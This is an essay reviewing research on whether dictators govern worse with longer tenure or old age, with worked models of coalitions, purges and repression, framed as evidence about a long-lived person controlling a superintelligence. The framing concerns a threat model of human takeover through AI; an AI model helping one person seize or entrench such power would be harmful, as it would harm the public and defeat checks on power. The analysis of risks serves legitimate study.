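# How Long Tenure and Old Age Change Rulers' Conduct, and What Follows for Long-Lived Controllers of Superintelligence

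## Tenure, age and remaining time: what is measured and why it is hard

Political scientists and economists have tested whether rulers govern worse the longer they stay in office and the older they get. They compare leaders' ages and the dates they took and lost power with yearly scores for how governments treated people. The proposed reasons for a decline differ. A ruler who has beaten every rival may no longer need to please anyone. Advisers may stop passing on bad news. Aging may impair a ruler's judgment of risk, and a ruler who expects to die soon may care little about what happens in twenty years.

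Which of these reasons is right also matters for a kind of ruler who does not exist yet. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* raises the worry that one person or a small group could use AI to take over the world. The extreme case is a controller, a person whose instructions a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks) reliably follows. A controller might hold power for a very long time, and might not age if the AI found a way to stop ageing. Past rulers are the closest evidence we have of how a controller would behave. If old age made them worse, a controller who did not age would avoid the problem, but if years in office did, the controller would be exposed to those effects for as long as they held power.

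### Five things that tend to move together

Tenure is the time a ruler has already spent in office. Time horizon is the further time a ruler expects to stay in power. The risk of natural death shortens it, as does removal risk, which is the yearly probability that a ruler loses office for any other reason. Personalism is the degree to which power lies with one ruler rather than with a party, army or other institution. Repression is state coercion of opponents or the public, from bans on assembly to torture and killing. Researchers often use a ruler's age as a stand-in for one of these.

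Paul Biya, the president of Cameroon, shows how loosely tenure, age and remaining time can be related. Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026) gives his age as 93 and his time in office as nearly 44 years, so he took over at about 49. In his second year he could expect to live for decades, and his remaining time in office depended on whether anyone would remove him. Now the main limit is death. GZERO Media's *Africa's age gap*, written before Cameroon's 2025 election, noted that an eighth seven-year term could keep him in power until he was 100, though a man of his age may well not live to complete it. King Salman of Saudi Arabia is nearly as old, at 90, but has reigned only since 2015. If age drives conduct, Salman should resemble Biya today, but if tenure does, he should look more like Biya in the early 1990s, when Biya had ruled for about as long as Salman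 has now.

Personalism does not depend on how long a ruler has been in office. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005) opens with a boast by Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Ivory Coast from 1960 to 1993: "There is no number two, three, or four." A ruler could have said that in his first year or his thirtieth. *Elderhood and compliance* (Magni Berton and Panel 2014), drawing on earlier work by Barbara Geddes, describes military regimes that avoid such rulers by choosing an officer known for legalism and low charisma, and that use coups much as parliaments use votes of no confidence. Twenty years in office is a different experience for such an officer than for a ruler like Houphouët-Boigny.

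### The data

Most of the research on leaders uses the Archigos dataset. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) describes a first version that covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and version 4.1 runs to the end of 2015. A newer project, documented in *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), goes back to 1789.

Anyone building such a dataset must first decide who the ruler is. Goemans and his co-authors choose the person who actually exercised power, usually the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential or mixed one, and the party chairman in a communist state. Rafael Trujillo did not formally hold the presidency of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, but he ran the country throughout, so they count his tenure as unbroken. The dataset also records how each leader gained and lost power. An exit can be regular (retirement,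 a term limit, a lost election), irregular (a coup, a revolt, an assassination), imposed by a foreign state, or a natural death, a category that includes illness and suicide.

Long rule is rare. The median leader in the original data held power for 729 days. The mean was 1,523 days because a small group stayed much longer, with the top 5% holding power for more than 16 years. Any claim about a ruler's third decade in power therefore rests on few cases. Goemans and colleagues also followed leaders for a year after they lost office. Of those whom domestic opponents removed irregularly, only about 20% avoided exile, prison or death, so a ruler who fears such a removal has more to lose than office.

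Researchers mostly measure rulers' conduct with three sets of scores. One of them, the Political Terror Scale, grades state violence from 1 to 5. At level 1 nobody goes to prison for their views and torture is exceptional, while at level 5 terror has spread to the whole population. According to the scale's *Documentation*, coders read the yearly human rights reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, and score each as if it were accurate and complete. A coder who hesitates between two levels must give the lower one. For 2024, the scale puts 6.6% of countries and territories at level 5 based on the State Department's reports, 10.5% based on Amnesty's and 12.5% based on those of Human Rights Watch. Part of that gap must come from coverage, since the State Department reported on 198 places and Human Rights Watch on 104.

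The CIRI index and its successor, CIRIGHTS, run in the opposite direction, with higher scores meaning greater respect for rights. QoG's *Physical Integrity Rights* explains that the index adds up scores for disappearances, extrajudicial killing, political imprisonment and torture into a total from 0 to 8. This total can hide large differences between the four. Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli, in *CIRIGHTS*, find that protection from torture is among the least respected of all human rights, while protections from the other three abuses are among the most respected.

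V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is much broader. The V-Dem (2026) release holds 531 indicators and 251 indices, many of them built from the judgments of country experts. Its physical integrity index, which Our World in Data also publishes, runs from 0 to 1 and covers political killings and torture by government. Other indicators cover censorship and election violence, so V-Dem can pick up milder repression that the two violence scales miss. Its weakness for this subject is hindsight, because experts can revise their ratings of past years when they learn more. These revisions should make the data more accurate on the whole, but an expert scoring a dictator's early years may already know how the dictator turned out. V-Dem also warns against comparing index values across versions.

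### Dictators are getting older

In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a 2025 conference paper, the political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Nyrup tests three explanations for the rise: medicine keeps dictators alive longer, dictators have become better at avoiding removal, or they are older when they first take power. Nyrup finds more support for the first two, and attributes the stable average age of democratic leaders to institutions that force regular turnover.

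According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why does America have such old leaders?* (2020), the average age of heads of government in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, fell from above 60 in 1950 to around 54, rather than staying flat. But the OECD is a fixed list of about three dozen countries, and some of them, such as Spain and Portugal, were dictatorships in 1950. The endpoints still roughly agree with those for democracies. For the world as a whole, Stockemer and Kolodziejczyk (2025), in *The Age of World Leaders*, put the average age of presidents and prime ministers in the 2020s slightly above 60.

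Pew Research Center found that the median age of 186 leaders was 63 in June 2026. Seven of the ten oldest govern countries that Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, classes as "not free". Democracies can have old leaders too. Donald Trump was about to turn 80, and only 16 of the 186 were older.

Nyrup also claims that ageing dictators bring lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. These claims rest on theory, matching (comparing similar countries with older and younger rulers) and difference-in-differences (comparing changes over time between groups). The source is a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much weight the claims deserve. If dictators are older now because they live longer and are harder to remove, they also stay in power longer, so comparing today's 65-year-olds with the 55-year-olds of 1950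 partly compares long tenures with short ones.

### Survivor bias

Comparing rulers in their tenth year with rulers in their first is the simplest way to test whether rulers get worse with time, but it can be badly misleading because only rulers who avoided removal reach a tenth year.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new rulers, half are mild and face a 20% risk of removal each year. The other half are harsh and face only a 5% risk, because harshness deters rivals. No ruler becomes milder or harsher over time, and none die.

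| Years since taking office | Mild rulers left | Harsh rulers left | Share harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 5 | 164 | 387 | 70% |
| 10 | 54 | 299 | 85% |
| 20 | 6 | 179 | 97% |

If 20% of the mild rulers and 5% of the harsh ones leave office each year, about 11% of the mild group and 60% of the harsh group remain after ten years. If the mild rulers score 2 on the Political Terror Scale and the harsh ones score 4, the average among those still in office rises from 3.0 to 3.7 over the decade. A researcher who plotted that average against tenure would think power had corrupted the rulers, even though none of them had changed.

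The example assumes that repression lengthens tenure, but anything that helps rulers stay in power will be overrepresented among the long-serving in the same way. If economic success protects rulers, those left after twenty years will be disproportionately good at running an economy, and that initial advantage could hide a real decline in their performance. Age can also affect who stays in power. Improta and Mannoni (2026), in *Rulers' Age and the Stability of Governments*, study 21 democracies and find that governments led by younger prime ministers have a lower risk of ending early by political choice.

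The usual remedy is leader fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each ruler only with himself or herself at other times. In the example above it gives the right answer, zero, but it does not remove the bias entirely. Suppose that some rulers turn harsh in their fifth year, others turn mild, and the mild ones promptly fall. The researcher then has many years of data on the first group's later conduct and almost none on the second's, so the sample still over-represents rulers who changed in the direction that kept them in power.

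### Age and tenure rise by one a year

Leader fixed effects also create a problem of their own, and for the question about unageing rulers it is the more serious one. Every year in office adds one year to a ruler's tenure and one year to the ruler's age. Suppose conduct depends on both in a straight line:

conduct = the ruler's own constant + a × age + b × tenure

Age is just age on taking office plus tenure, so the same equation can read:

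conduct = (the ruler's own constant + a × age on taking office) + (a + b) × tenure

The terms in the first bracket stay constant while the ruler is in office, so the fixed effect absorbs them. That leaves only the sum a + b, and no amount of data on the same rulers can separate a from b.

Suppose a ruler takes power at 50, and over the next twenty years repression rises from level 2 to level 4 on the Political Terror Scale. Tenure and age increase together, so this record can't show whether the rise came from tenure, age or both. Under a ruler who didn't age, we would expect repression to keep rising if tenure is the cause, but never to start rising if age is.

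Researchers usually add year effects as well, to remove worldwide shocks such as the end of the Cold War. The model then can't estimate even the sum of the linear effects of age and tenure. Tenure is the current year, which the year effects absorb, minus the year of taking office, which the leader effects absorb. *No country for old men* (Jong-A-Pin and Mierau 2011), an influential paper on dictators and economic growth, uses country, year and dictator effects together. Such a model has to rely on curvature, meaning departures from a straight line. Some curvature exists, since the yearly risk of dying climbs slowly at 50 and steeply at 80, but the result then depends on guessing the curve's shape correctly.

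One way to separate age from tenure is to compare rulers who have the same tenure but took office at different ages. However, this again means comparing different people, and it doesn't separate age from time horizon, since older rulers have fewer years left. A study of ordinary citizens, presented in N-IUSSP's *Does population aging erode democratic support?*, shows how much that can matter. It separates the two by using differences in life expectancy at a given age between men and women, and over time within a country. Among people with the same number of years left to live, older ones are more favourable to democracy, but among people of the same age, those with fewer years left are less favourable. These effects partly cancel, so looking only at age would show just the net effect. Although the study is of citizens rather than dictators, there is no obvious reason why age and time horizon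 should be easier to separate in rulers.

### Old rulers are often chosen because they are old

Comparing rulers who started young with rulers who started old can mislead, because starting age is often not a matter of chance. Magni Berton and Panel argue in *Strategic gerontocracy* (2017), and again in *Alternation through Death* (2018), that nondemocratic systems produce older leaders because people prefer an old ruler, whom they expect to die soon. Where no election can remove a ruler, choosing an old one sets a rough term limit. Nobody knows how a new ruler will turn out, so cautious selectors use this limit to reduce the damage a bad one could do.

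The Republic of Venice elected its head of state, the Doge, for life. Doges took office at 68 on average, while European kings of the same period, whom nobody chose, started at 33. Popes elected since 1503 have averaged 64 on election and reigned for about ten years, while US presidents have taken office at 55 on average. In the Soviet Union, Stalin took power at 44. His successors were 62 on average when they took power, and the two oldest, Andropov at 68 and Chernenko at 73, both died after short and peaceful tenures. These cases are hand-picked, but *Gerontocracy in a comparative perspective*, a review of the wider literature, reaches a similar view of autocracies. It adds that ageing leaders do not perform better in office, which counts against the idea that selectors choose older leaders for their wisdom.

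This claim is about why some regimes pick old men, so it fits with Nyrup's finding that starting age does little to explain the rise in dictators' average age since 1950.

Strategic choice makes the effect of age hard to isolate. A committee strong enough to pick a ruler for being close to death is probably strong enough to restrain that ruler in other ways, whereas a colonel who seizes power at 35 has no such committee. So a comparison of old and young newcomers is partly a comparison of low personalism with high. The ruler's age also changes how other people behave. Magni Berton and Panel find that violent rebellion was less likely in dictatorships with older dictators, across 160 countries from 1960 to 2008. Presumably opponents would rather wait for an old dictator to die than fight, an option they would not have against an unageing ruler. So an old dictator who represses less may simply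 have fewer rebels to repress.

### Close elections and deaths in office

Researchers want a chance event that gives a country an older or newer ruler for reasons unrelated to the country's condition. Very close elections come near to this. If a 70-year-old beats a 45-year-old by a few hundred votes, luck largely decided the winner, so countries where the older candidate narrowly won can be fairly compared with countries where the younger one did. *Leader age and international conflict* applies this method to war. The method addresses strategic selection, but it works only where elections are real and close, which excludes nearly every ruler who resembles a controller. It also doesn't separate the effect of age from that of remaining time, because the older winner still has a shorter time horizon.

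Researchers can use natural deaths to study dictators. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so Jones and Olken used such deaths to test whether individual leaders affect growth at all. Their data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated, since trouble in the country may have provoked the killing. Of the 77 natural and accidental deaths, 57 had usable growth figures.

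For each death they took average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. They did not ask whether growth rose or fell. A good leader's death should lower it and a bad leader's should raise it, so the average could be zero even if leaders matter enormously (and the average was in fact almost exactly zero). They asked whether the swings, in either direction, were larger than the country's ordinary ups and downs would produce. Their statistic, J, is the average squared swing divided by the squared swing that noise alone would give, so that J is 1 if leaders make no difference. It came out at 1.312. To turn this into an effect size they used

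effect of leader quality = √((J − 1) × σ² / T)

where σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five-year window. The result is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for one standard deviation of leader quality, roughly the distance between a middling leader and one better than five in six. The formula treats each successor as an independent draw. If successors tend to resemble the people they replace, the true effect is larger. As a check, Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier than they did, and the unusual swings vanished.

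Among autocrats the effect was 2.1 points. No effect was detectable among democrats, though splitting 57 deaths in two leaves small groups. Within the autocracies, the effect was strong where there were no political parties and absent where there were parties, and it was much stronger without a legislature than with one. China, for example, grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. So a leader's character matters most when the leader is least constrained, as a controller of superintelligence would be.

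Jones and Olken also checked whether a leader's age or tenure predicted how growth changed after his death. If long rule makes rulers worse at managing an economy, growth should recover more after the death of a man thirty years in power than after the death of a man three years in. Neither age nor tenure predicted the change in growth, among autocrats or in general. This is evidence against a large and general decay, at least in growth, but the test could miss a smaller effect because the sample is small and growth is noisy. The leaders who died were also eight years older than the typical leader in power, so there were few young ones to compare them with. Finally, the model behind the main estimates assumes that a leader's quality stays fixed for life, but whether it does is the question in dispute.

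A death also removes only the ruler. *When Dictators Die* (2016) counted 11 of the world's 55 dictators as 69 or older and argues that their deaths will probably leave their systems in place. If long tenure does its harm by weakening courts, parties and the civil service, a successor inherits those weakened institutions, and growth may not recover at all in the next five years.

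## How rulers grow secure and then provide less

New rulers usually owe their position to other people, such as the officers who carried out a coup or the party bosses who settled a succession. These allies can often remove them. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016) draws on Milan Svolik's data on dictators between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means, and in more than two thirds of those cases regime insiders overthrew them. The median dictator lasted three and a half years, and only about one in ten lasted twenty.

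### How some rulers escape their allies

Svolik (2012) explains why a few dictators last for decades by looking at the struggle between the ruler and these allies, using a model from Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. A ruler can use the office to take power from the allies bit by bit, for example by giving a cousin command of the troops in the capital. The allies can threaten a coup to deter this, but a coup is dangerous and they may not see exactly what the ruler is doing, so they may let a small step pass. Each step makes a coup harder to win, and after enough of them the allies can no longer remove the ruler. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested before that point and established after it.

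Losing power is worse for the allies than losing money. If the ruler withholds their share of the oil revenue, they are poorer this year but can still threaten a coup to get it next year. But if the ruler takes away their control of the army, they cannot enforce any later promise.

Among the dictators in Svolik's data who lost power in their first five years, 78% fell to coups. The share was 74% in years 6 to 10, 52% in years 11 to 15 and 12% in years 25 to 30. Some of this decline must come from old age, because coups make up a smaller share of exits when more rulers die in office. But if coup risk had stayed at, say, 6% a year, the yearly risk of losing power in any other way would have had to rise from under 2% to 44% to produce these shares. Dictators' overall risk of losing power falls over time, so those in their third decade face a lower risk of coups than newer ones.

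That still doesn't show that any individual ruler became safer. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 rulers described earlier, each ruler's risk of removal stayed constant, but the average risk among those still in power fell from 12.5% at the start to 7.3% after ten years and 5.5% after twenty, because the more vulnerable rulers had gone. McGovern also objects that Svolik uses tenure as a stand-in for a ruler's power over the allies, which makes the explanation of long tenure nearly circular.

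### Do purges make rulers safer?

A better test would look directly at how rulers treat their allies. McGovern studies purges, in which a ruler removes powerful officials from their posts. Purges might work because coup plotters have to find one another, agree on a replacement and trust everyone involved, while publicly professing loyalty to the ruler. Purging one well-connected minister can cut several links between potential plotters at once, since anyone who wants to look loyal will avoid the outcast. The ruler only needs to destroy the minister's power, not acquire it. Stalin defeated Trotsky's wing of the Communist Party, then Bukharin's, and stayed in office until his death in 1953.

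McGovern tested this on 109 dictators who took office in 1990 or later and served at least a year, using CIA lists of cabinet members to count how many each dictator replaced. Dictators who replaced 16% of their cabinet a year had a 40% lower risk of losing power in the first four years than those who replaced 9%, and a 47% lower risk after the seventh. There was no clear effect between those periods, perhaps because many term limits fall due then. These estimates rest on only 20 to 28 exits from power in each period, and they don't show whether the dictators became secure before or after they replaced cabinet members.

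Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers often become safe from coups before they purge. A purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif. Purges are also rarely secret, although in Svolik's model a ruler would never dare to purge allies openly, because allies who could see everything would rebel immediately. Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues.

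Sudduth explains open purges by supposing that a ruler's allies are sometimes temporarily weak. Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of success today, but 40% next year if the ruler did nothing. If the ruler carries out a purge that lowers next year's chance to 20%, the allies gain nothing by striking now, so they accept it. A larger purge would leave them worse off next year than they are today, so they would strike. In general, the ruler can safely cut next year's chance to today's level but no further. If today's chance is already higher than next year's would be without a purge, no purge is safe.

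One such moment comes just after a successful coup, when everybody has seen that the new ruler has enough armed support to win. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in a 1969 coup and later dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them attempted a coup, but it failed because too few others joined. Sudduth finds strong support for the argument in data on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. If rulers tend to purge when they are safe, purges will seem to prolong their rule even if they have no effect on it.

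Purging officials may even harm the ruler. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, studied autocratic cabinets from 1967 to 2020 and separated officials the ruler dismissed from those moved to another post. In the median year, a dictator dismissed about one in seven top officials and moved about as many. Dismissals were associated with a higher risk of losing power, and moves with a lower risk. Officials who expect another job have a reason to keep the regime going, and frequent moves leave them little time to build a following. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. Two went on to run the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two took over state companies, and only one retired.

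McGovern's measure may explain part of the disagreement. It ignores moves within the cabinet but counts a minister who leaves to run a state company as a departure, so some apparent purges may have been comfortable transfers. Baturo and Olar also cover a much longer period and control for failed coups and other threats that might prompt a ruler to dismiss people. It is therefore doubtful that purging is why long-serving rulers face fewer coups.

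### Why loyalty gets cheaper

A ruler may also grow safer because the remaining supporters have more to lose. This idea is part of selectorate theory, which treats politics as a bargain in which the leader provides rewards and the supporters keep the leader in power (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2018). The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. The winning coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy and perhaps a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

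The leader can reward these people with public goods, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, which only the coalition receives. Public goods include national defence, schools and civil liberties, while a licence to take bribes is a private good. The size of the coalition determines which is cheaper. Giving $10,000 each to 500 supporters costs $5 million, but giving it to 5 million costs $50 billion, and building hospitals is then a better way to reward them. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with large coalitions will govern better, whatever their character.

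The coalition in a real regime can be hard to identify. McGovern notes that selectorate theorists define the Soviet coalition as half the members of the Communist Party, although in practice a small circle at the top chose the leader and the party ratified the choice.

Early versions of the theory assumed that a new leader learns at once which supporters to trust and replaces the others. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, January 2026) assumes instead that this takes years. A leader coming to power accepts help from whoever offers it. Afterwards everyone has a reason to hide their feelings. Supporters flatter the leader, and the leader keeps telling them all that their places are safe, up to the day the leader dismisses them. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet in 1959, two were out by the end of that year and four more lost their posts in 1960.

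In each round of the model, the leader first decides how much to spend on public and private goods. The population then decides whether to rebel. Next, the coalition decides whether to keep the leader and, if there is a rebellion, whether to suppress it. Finally, a surviving leader identifies and replaces some of the supporters they distrust.

If a₀ is the share of people whom the leader would trust on knowing them properly, and q is the yearly chance of finding out each one who falls short, then after t years

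share of trusted supporters = a₀ / (a₀ + (1 − a₀)(1 − q)ᵗ)

and the risk that a supporter loses their place in a given year is q times the share who are not trusted. Suppose the leader would trust half of all possible supporters and each year finds out one in five of the rest.

| Years in power | Trusted supporters | Risk of replacement that year | Chance of keeping one's place for ten more years |
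|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 75% | 4.9% | 78% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.9% | 91% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2% | 99% |

The last column assumes the leader stays in power. The formula also assumes the leader never mistakes a trusted supporter for a distrusted one, and has been watching potential replacements as closely as the people they would replace. If the replacements were complete strangers, the average risk of replacement after ten years would be 3.5%, still far below the initial 10%.

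A supporter under a new leader has little better than an even chance of still being there in ten years, so promises of future rewards are worth little and the leader has to pay well now. After ten years in power the same promises are worth much more. Supporters in the model keep the leader if

rewards now + expected future rewards − current discontent ≥ what they could expect after deposing the leader

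Suppose the rewards that supporters expect in the future rise by 2 units. The leader could leave current rewards alone and be safer, or cut them by 2 and be no safer than before. Melnick and colleagues show that the leader will choose something in between, such as a cut of 1.5. The supporters are then half a unit more loyal, even though they currently receive less.

The population loses more than the leader's coalition does. Public goods please the coalition and also give everyone else less reason to rebel. But as the coalition grows more loyal, it becomes more willing to put down a rebellion, so fewer people will risk one. The leader then has less need to keep the public content, and private goods take up a growing share of what the leader still provides.

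In this argument, the leader wants the same things in year twenty as in year one, but can get them while giving supporters less. The argument doesn't assume that power corrupts the leader or that age weakens their judgment. If tenure does harm this way, rulers who didn't age would behave the same way for as long as they depended on supporters, and might provide even less. An earlier version of *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2023) includes a yearly risk that the leader dies. The lower that risk, the more a place in the coalition is worth, and the less the leader has to give supporters today to keep them loyal.

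### What the data show

Melnick and colleagues tested these predictions on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Their statistical model includes year fixed effects, as well as country fixed effects so that each country is compared only with itself at other times. It also controls for coalition size in the previous year, national income, population, economic growth and natural resources.

The main outcomes are based on V-Dem's expert ratings. Public-sector corruption stands in for private goods, and equal access to public services across political groups stands in for public goods. The measure of total rewards combines these two with freedom of assembly, and counts corruption as a benefit because the leader's supporters profit from it. For scale, the table compares the effect of tenure with that of a large increase in coalition size, from the 25th to the 70th percentile.

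| Outcome | Coefficient on log tenure | Change from year 1 to year 10 (standard deviations) | Change with a much larger coalition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | −0.019 | −0.13 | about +1 |
| Public goods | −0.011 | about −0.1 | about +0.4 |
| Private share of goods | +0.008 | about +0.1 | about −0.25 |
| Freedom of assembly | −0.018 | about −0.2 | +1.2 |

All four tenure effects are statistically significant but small. Freedom of assembly, measured from 0 to 1, falls by about 0.04 between a leader's first and tenth year. The effect of the larger coalition is about six times as large, so a democracy with a long-serving leader will usually still be much freer than a dictatorship with a new one.

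The model uses the logarithm of tenure, so each doubling of a leader's time in office has, by assumption, the same effect. Going from year one to year two matters as much as going from year ten to year twenty, and a second drop of 0.04 would take until year 100. No ruler in the data held office for nearly that long, and in the learning example almost all the change happens by year twenty.

Longer tenure also goes with more torture (a coefficient of +0.019) and more restrictions on the press, but has no significant effect on the Political Terror Scale. These results only weakly support the idea that rulers become more violent in general, though the scale has only five levels and can miss gradual changes.

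The result for public goods depends on how one measures them. A country can score well on equal access to services even if everyone gets equally little. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Online Appendix for: Political Life Cycles*, therefore look at spending on health, education and defence as a share of the economy. All three fall with tenure, but none of the declines is statistically significant. When the researchers multiply each kind of spending by equality of access, only the result for defence is significant. Spending is also an imperfect measure, because a large school budget may go to teachers who never turn up, and many dictatorships don't publish spending figures.

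### Is tenure the cause?

Country fixed effects do not remove survivor bias. Suppose a country has a mild ruler for four years and then a harsh one for twenty, and neither changes how they rule. Every observation of that country from the fifth year of a tenure onwards comes from the harsh ruler, so freedom will seem to fall as tenure rises.

Leader fixed effects deal with this more directly. When Melnick and colleagues used them, the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained significant. The other results kept the same direction but lost significance. The average leader in the data serves only about four years, which leaves few years to compare for each leader, so the other effects may still be real. Still, the evidence that individual rulers change is much stronger for civil liberties and torture than for public goods or corruption.

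Even those two results may be biased, because both outcomes come from V-Dem, whose experts may rate a dictator's early years with hindsight. The data on press restrictions come from Freedom House, so V-Dem's experts can't have biased that result, but it is one of those that lost significance with leader fixed effects.

Leader fixed effects also can't separate tenure from age. The 2023 version of the study addresses this by controlling for each leader's age and for whether the leader would die of a chronic illness within five years. It uses country effects, so it can compare leaders who took office at different ages. The tenure effects on freedom of assembly, torture and public goods remained significant, while age had a detectable effect only on press freedom, which was slightly greater under older leaders. This suggests that time in office does more harm than ageing, so a ruler who didn't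 age might still govern worse the longer they stayed. However, this method separates tenure from age by comparing different leaders, so it is again open to survivor bias.

Another difficulty is that rulers can change institutions. A leader who bans rival parties shrinks the coalition, and by the study's estimates this does far more damage than ten years of ordinary tenure. Melnick and colleagues hold coalition size constant, which leaves that damage out, so they may understate the effects of long rule. But if their measure misses some of the shrinkage, their estimate of tenure's effect will wrongly include the effects of that shrinkage. They say the results are also strong when they keep only countries where the coalition did not change during a leader's tenure. But leaders who never changed their institutions may be unusual in other ways.

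They also tested whether competence explains the pattern by adding a measure of economic growth under each leader, which left the tenure effects almost unchanged. The concern was that new leaders might spend heavily because nobody knows yet how good they are, and that incompetent ones might then lose office. If competent leaders do tend to stay in office, long-serving leaders should be better than average at providing public goods, and the data would understate any decline.

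The study's main gap is that it doesn't observe the learning directly. It shows that long-serving leaders provide less, but not whether they have stopped replacing people. McGovern's cabinet data suggest that they haven't. Dictators replaced about 17% to 18% of their ministers a year, much the same early and late in their tenures. In the learning example, the rate should have fallen by four fifths within ten years. Cabinets are only a rough guide to who matters, and some ministers retire. But War on the Rocks describes Xi Jinping removing dozens of senior officers in less than three years, many of whom he had promoted himself, even though he had been in power since 2012 and should have known whom to trust by then.

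Steady replacement fits better with McGovern's view that long-serving rulers keep their allies weak. Supporters may then accept less because they can't organise against the ruler, even though their positions are no safer. Both explanations predict that rulers will provide less over time, so we can't use the decline in freedom of assembly to tell which is right. But in the learning model the decline levels off once the ruler has found people to trust, whereas a ruler who keeps weakening allies could go on cutting what they receive until they have no bargaining power left.

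## Whether rulers become more repressive over time

A ruler whose allies have become weak or loyal can safely give everyone less. That alone is no reason to repress more, because police and prisons cost money that the ruler could keep. The main argument for expecting repression to grow is that rulers who have killed opponents will probably suffer more if they lose power, so they have more reason to fear losing it and to use further repression to prevent that.

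### How old crimes lead to new ones

Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2016), in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, turn this fear into a model. Each ruler has a stock of wrongdoing, S, which changes from one year to the next:

S(t+1) = δS(t) + r(t) + χc(t)

In this equation, r is the year's repression and c is the money the ruler takes from the country, for example through bribes. The number χ converts this theft into units of repression, and is below 1 if people resent theft less than repression. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of old wrongs that people still hold against the ruler a year later.

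Once the stock passes a certain level, people organise to overthrow the ruler. If they succeed, they punish the ruler in proportion to the stock. The ruler's expected punishment in any year is therefore the chance of losing power multiplied by the punishment, and repression reduces that chance.

In the model's main worked example, a ruler who faces an organised opposition and doesn't repress has a 50% chance of losing power that year. Spending 44 units on repression lowers the chance to about 4%. For a ruler with a stock of 5, this reduces the expected punishment from 2.5 to 0.2, which hardly justifies the spending. With a stock of 100, the expected punishment falls from 50 to 3.9, so the ruler has a strong reason to repress. Repressing also adds to the stock, which makes that reason even stronger the next year.

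If r and c stay the same every year, the stock settles at (r + χc) / (1 − δ). Larcom and colleagues set δ and χ at 0.6 and give the ruler 50 units a year to spend. A ruler who takes 2 units and represses nobody ends up with a stock of 3. One who takes 6 and spends 44 on repression ends up at 119. These are examples of a mild and a harsh steady state, which a ruler has no reason to leave. Rulers do better to behave and let people forget when the stock is below a critical level between the two, and to repress when it is above that level.

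The table follows two rulers who each take 30 units a year and repress nobody until an opposition forms. The first ruler's opponents organise when the stock passes 25, and the second's when it passes 40. The critical level is 35. (This level and the spending figures are illustrative. In the full model, the ruler works out the best amounts each year.)

| Year | Stock if opponents organise at 25 | Stock if opponents organise at 40 |
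|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 18 | 35 |
| 5 | 9 | 42 |
| 6 | 6 | 73 |
| 8 | 4 | 102 |
| 10 | 3 | 113 |

The two rulers have the same character and behave identically for two years. The first meets opposition in year 2 with a stock of 29, cuts theft to 2 units and soon has little to fear. The second meets opposition in year 5 with a stock of 42, starts spending 44 units a year on repression, and becomes a tyrant because the public put up with more at first.

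The stock of wrongs grows much larger when forgetting is slower. It settles at 2.5 times each year's wrongs when δ is 0.6, and at ten times when δ is 0.9. At the higher value, theft of 30 units a year would take the stock towards 180 rather than 45, so modest wrongs could put a ruler past the critical level.

Most of the worsening in the table happens within five years of the opposition forming, rather than gradually. A ruler in year 40 would be barely harsher than in year 10. The model includes no ageing or natural death, so an unageing ruler could fall into the same trap, provided that somebody could still remove and punish them.

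### Why a ruler takes the first step

Larcom and colleagues assume that a ruler doesn't know how much repression people will tolerate and has to find out by trying. A ruler who did know would stop just short of that limit.

Suppose a ruler thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. At the start, the chance that it lies above 60 is 40%. If the stock reaches 30 and nobody has organised, the ruler knows the limit is above 30, and the chance that it lies above 60 rises to 40/70, or 57%. Having got away with this much, the ruler is more hopeful of getting away with a lot more. The next step is also riskier, since the chance that the limit lies within the next 10 units has risen from 10% to 14%, but the ruler may well decide that the extra money is worth the risk.

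Some of these rulers will cross the line, end up in the harsh steady state and wish they had never started. As evidence of such regret, Larcom and colleagues cite a 2003 conversation in which Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe told a former minister that he had really enjoyed the early days. This is weak evidence, because most people could say the same after 23 years in a job.

In the model, a ruler who is certain that nobody could ever revolt behaves very differently. Nothing limits their theft and they have no fear to drive repression, so they take all 50 units every year and spend nothing on repression unless they enjoy it for its own sake.

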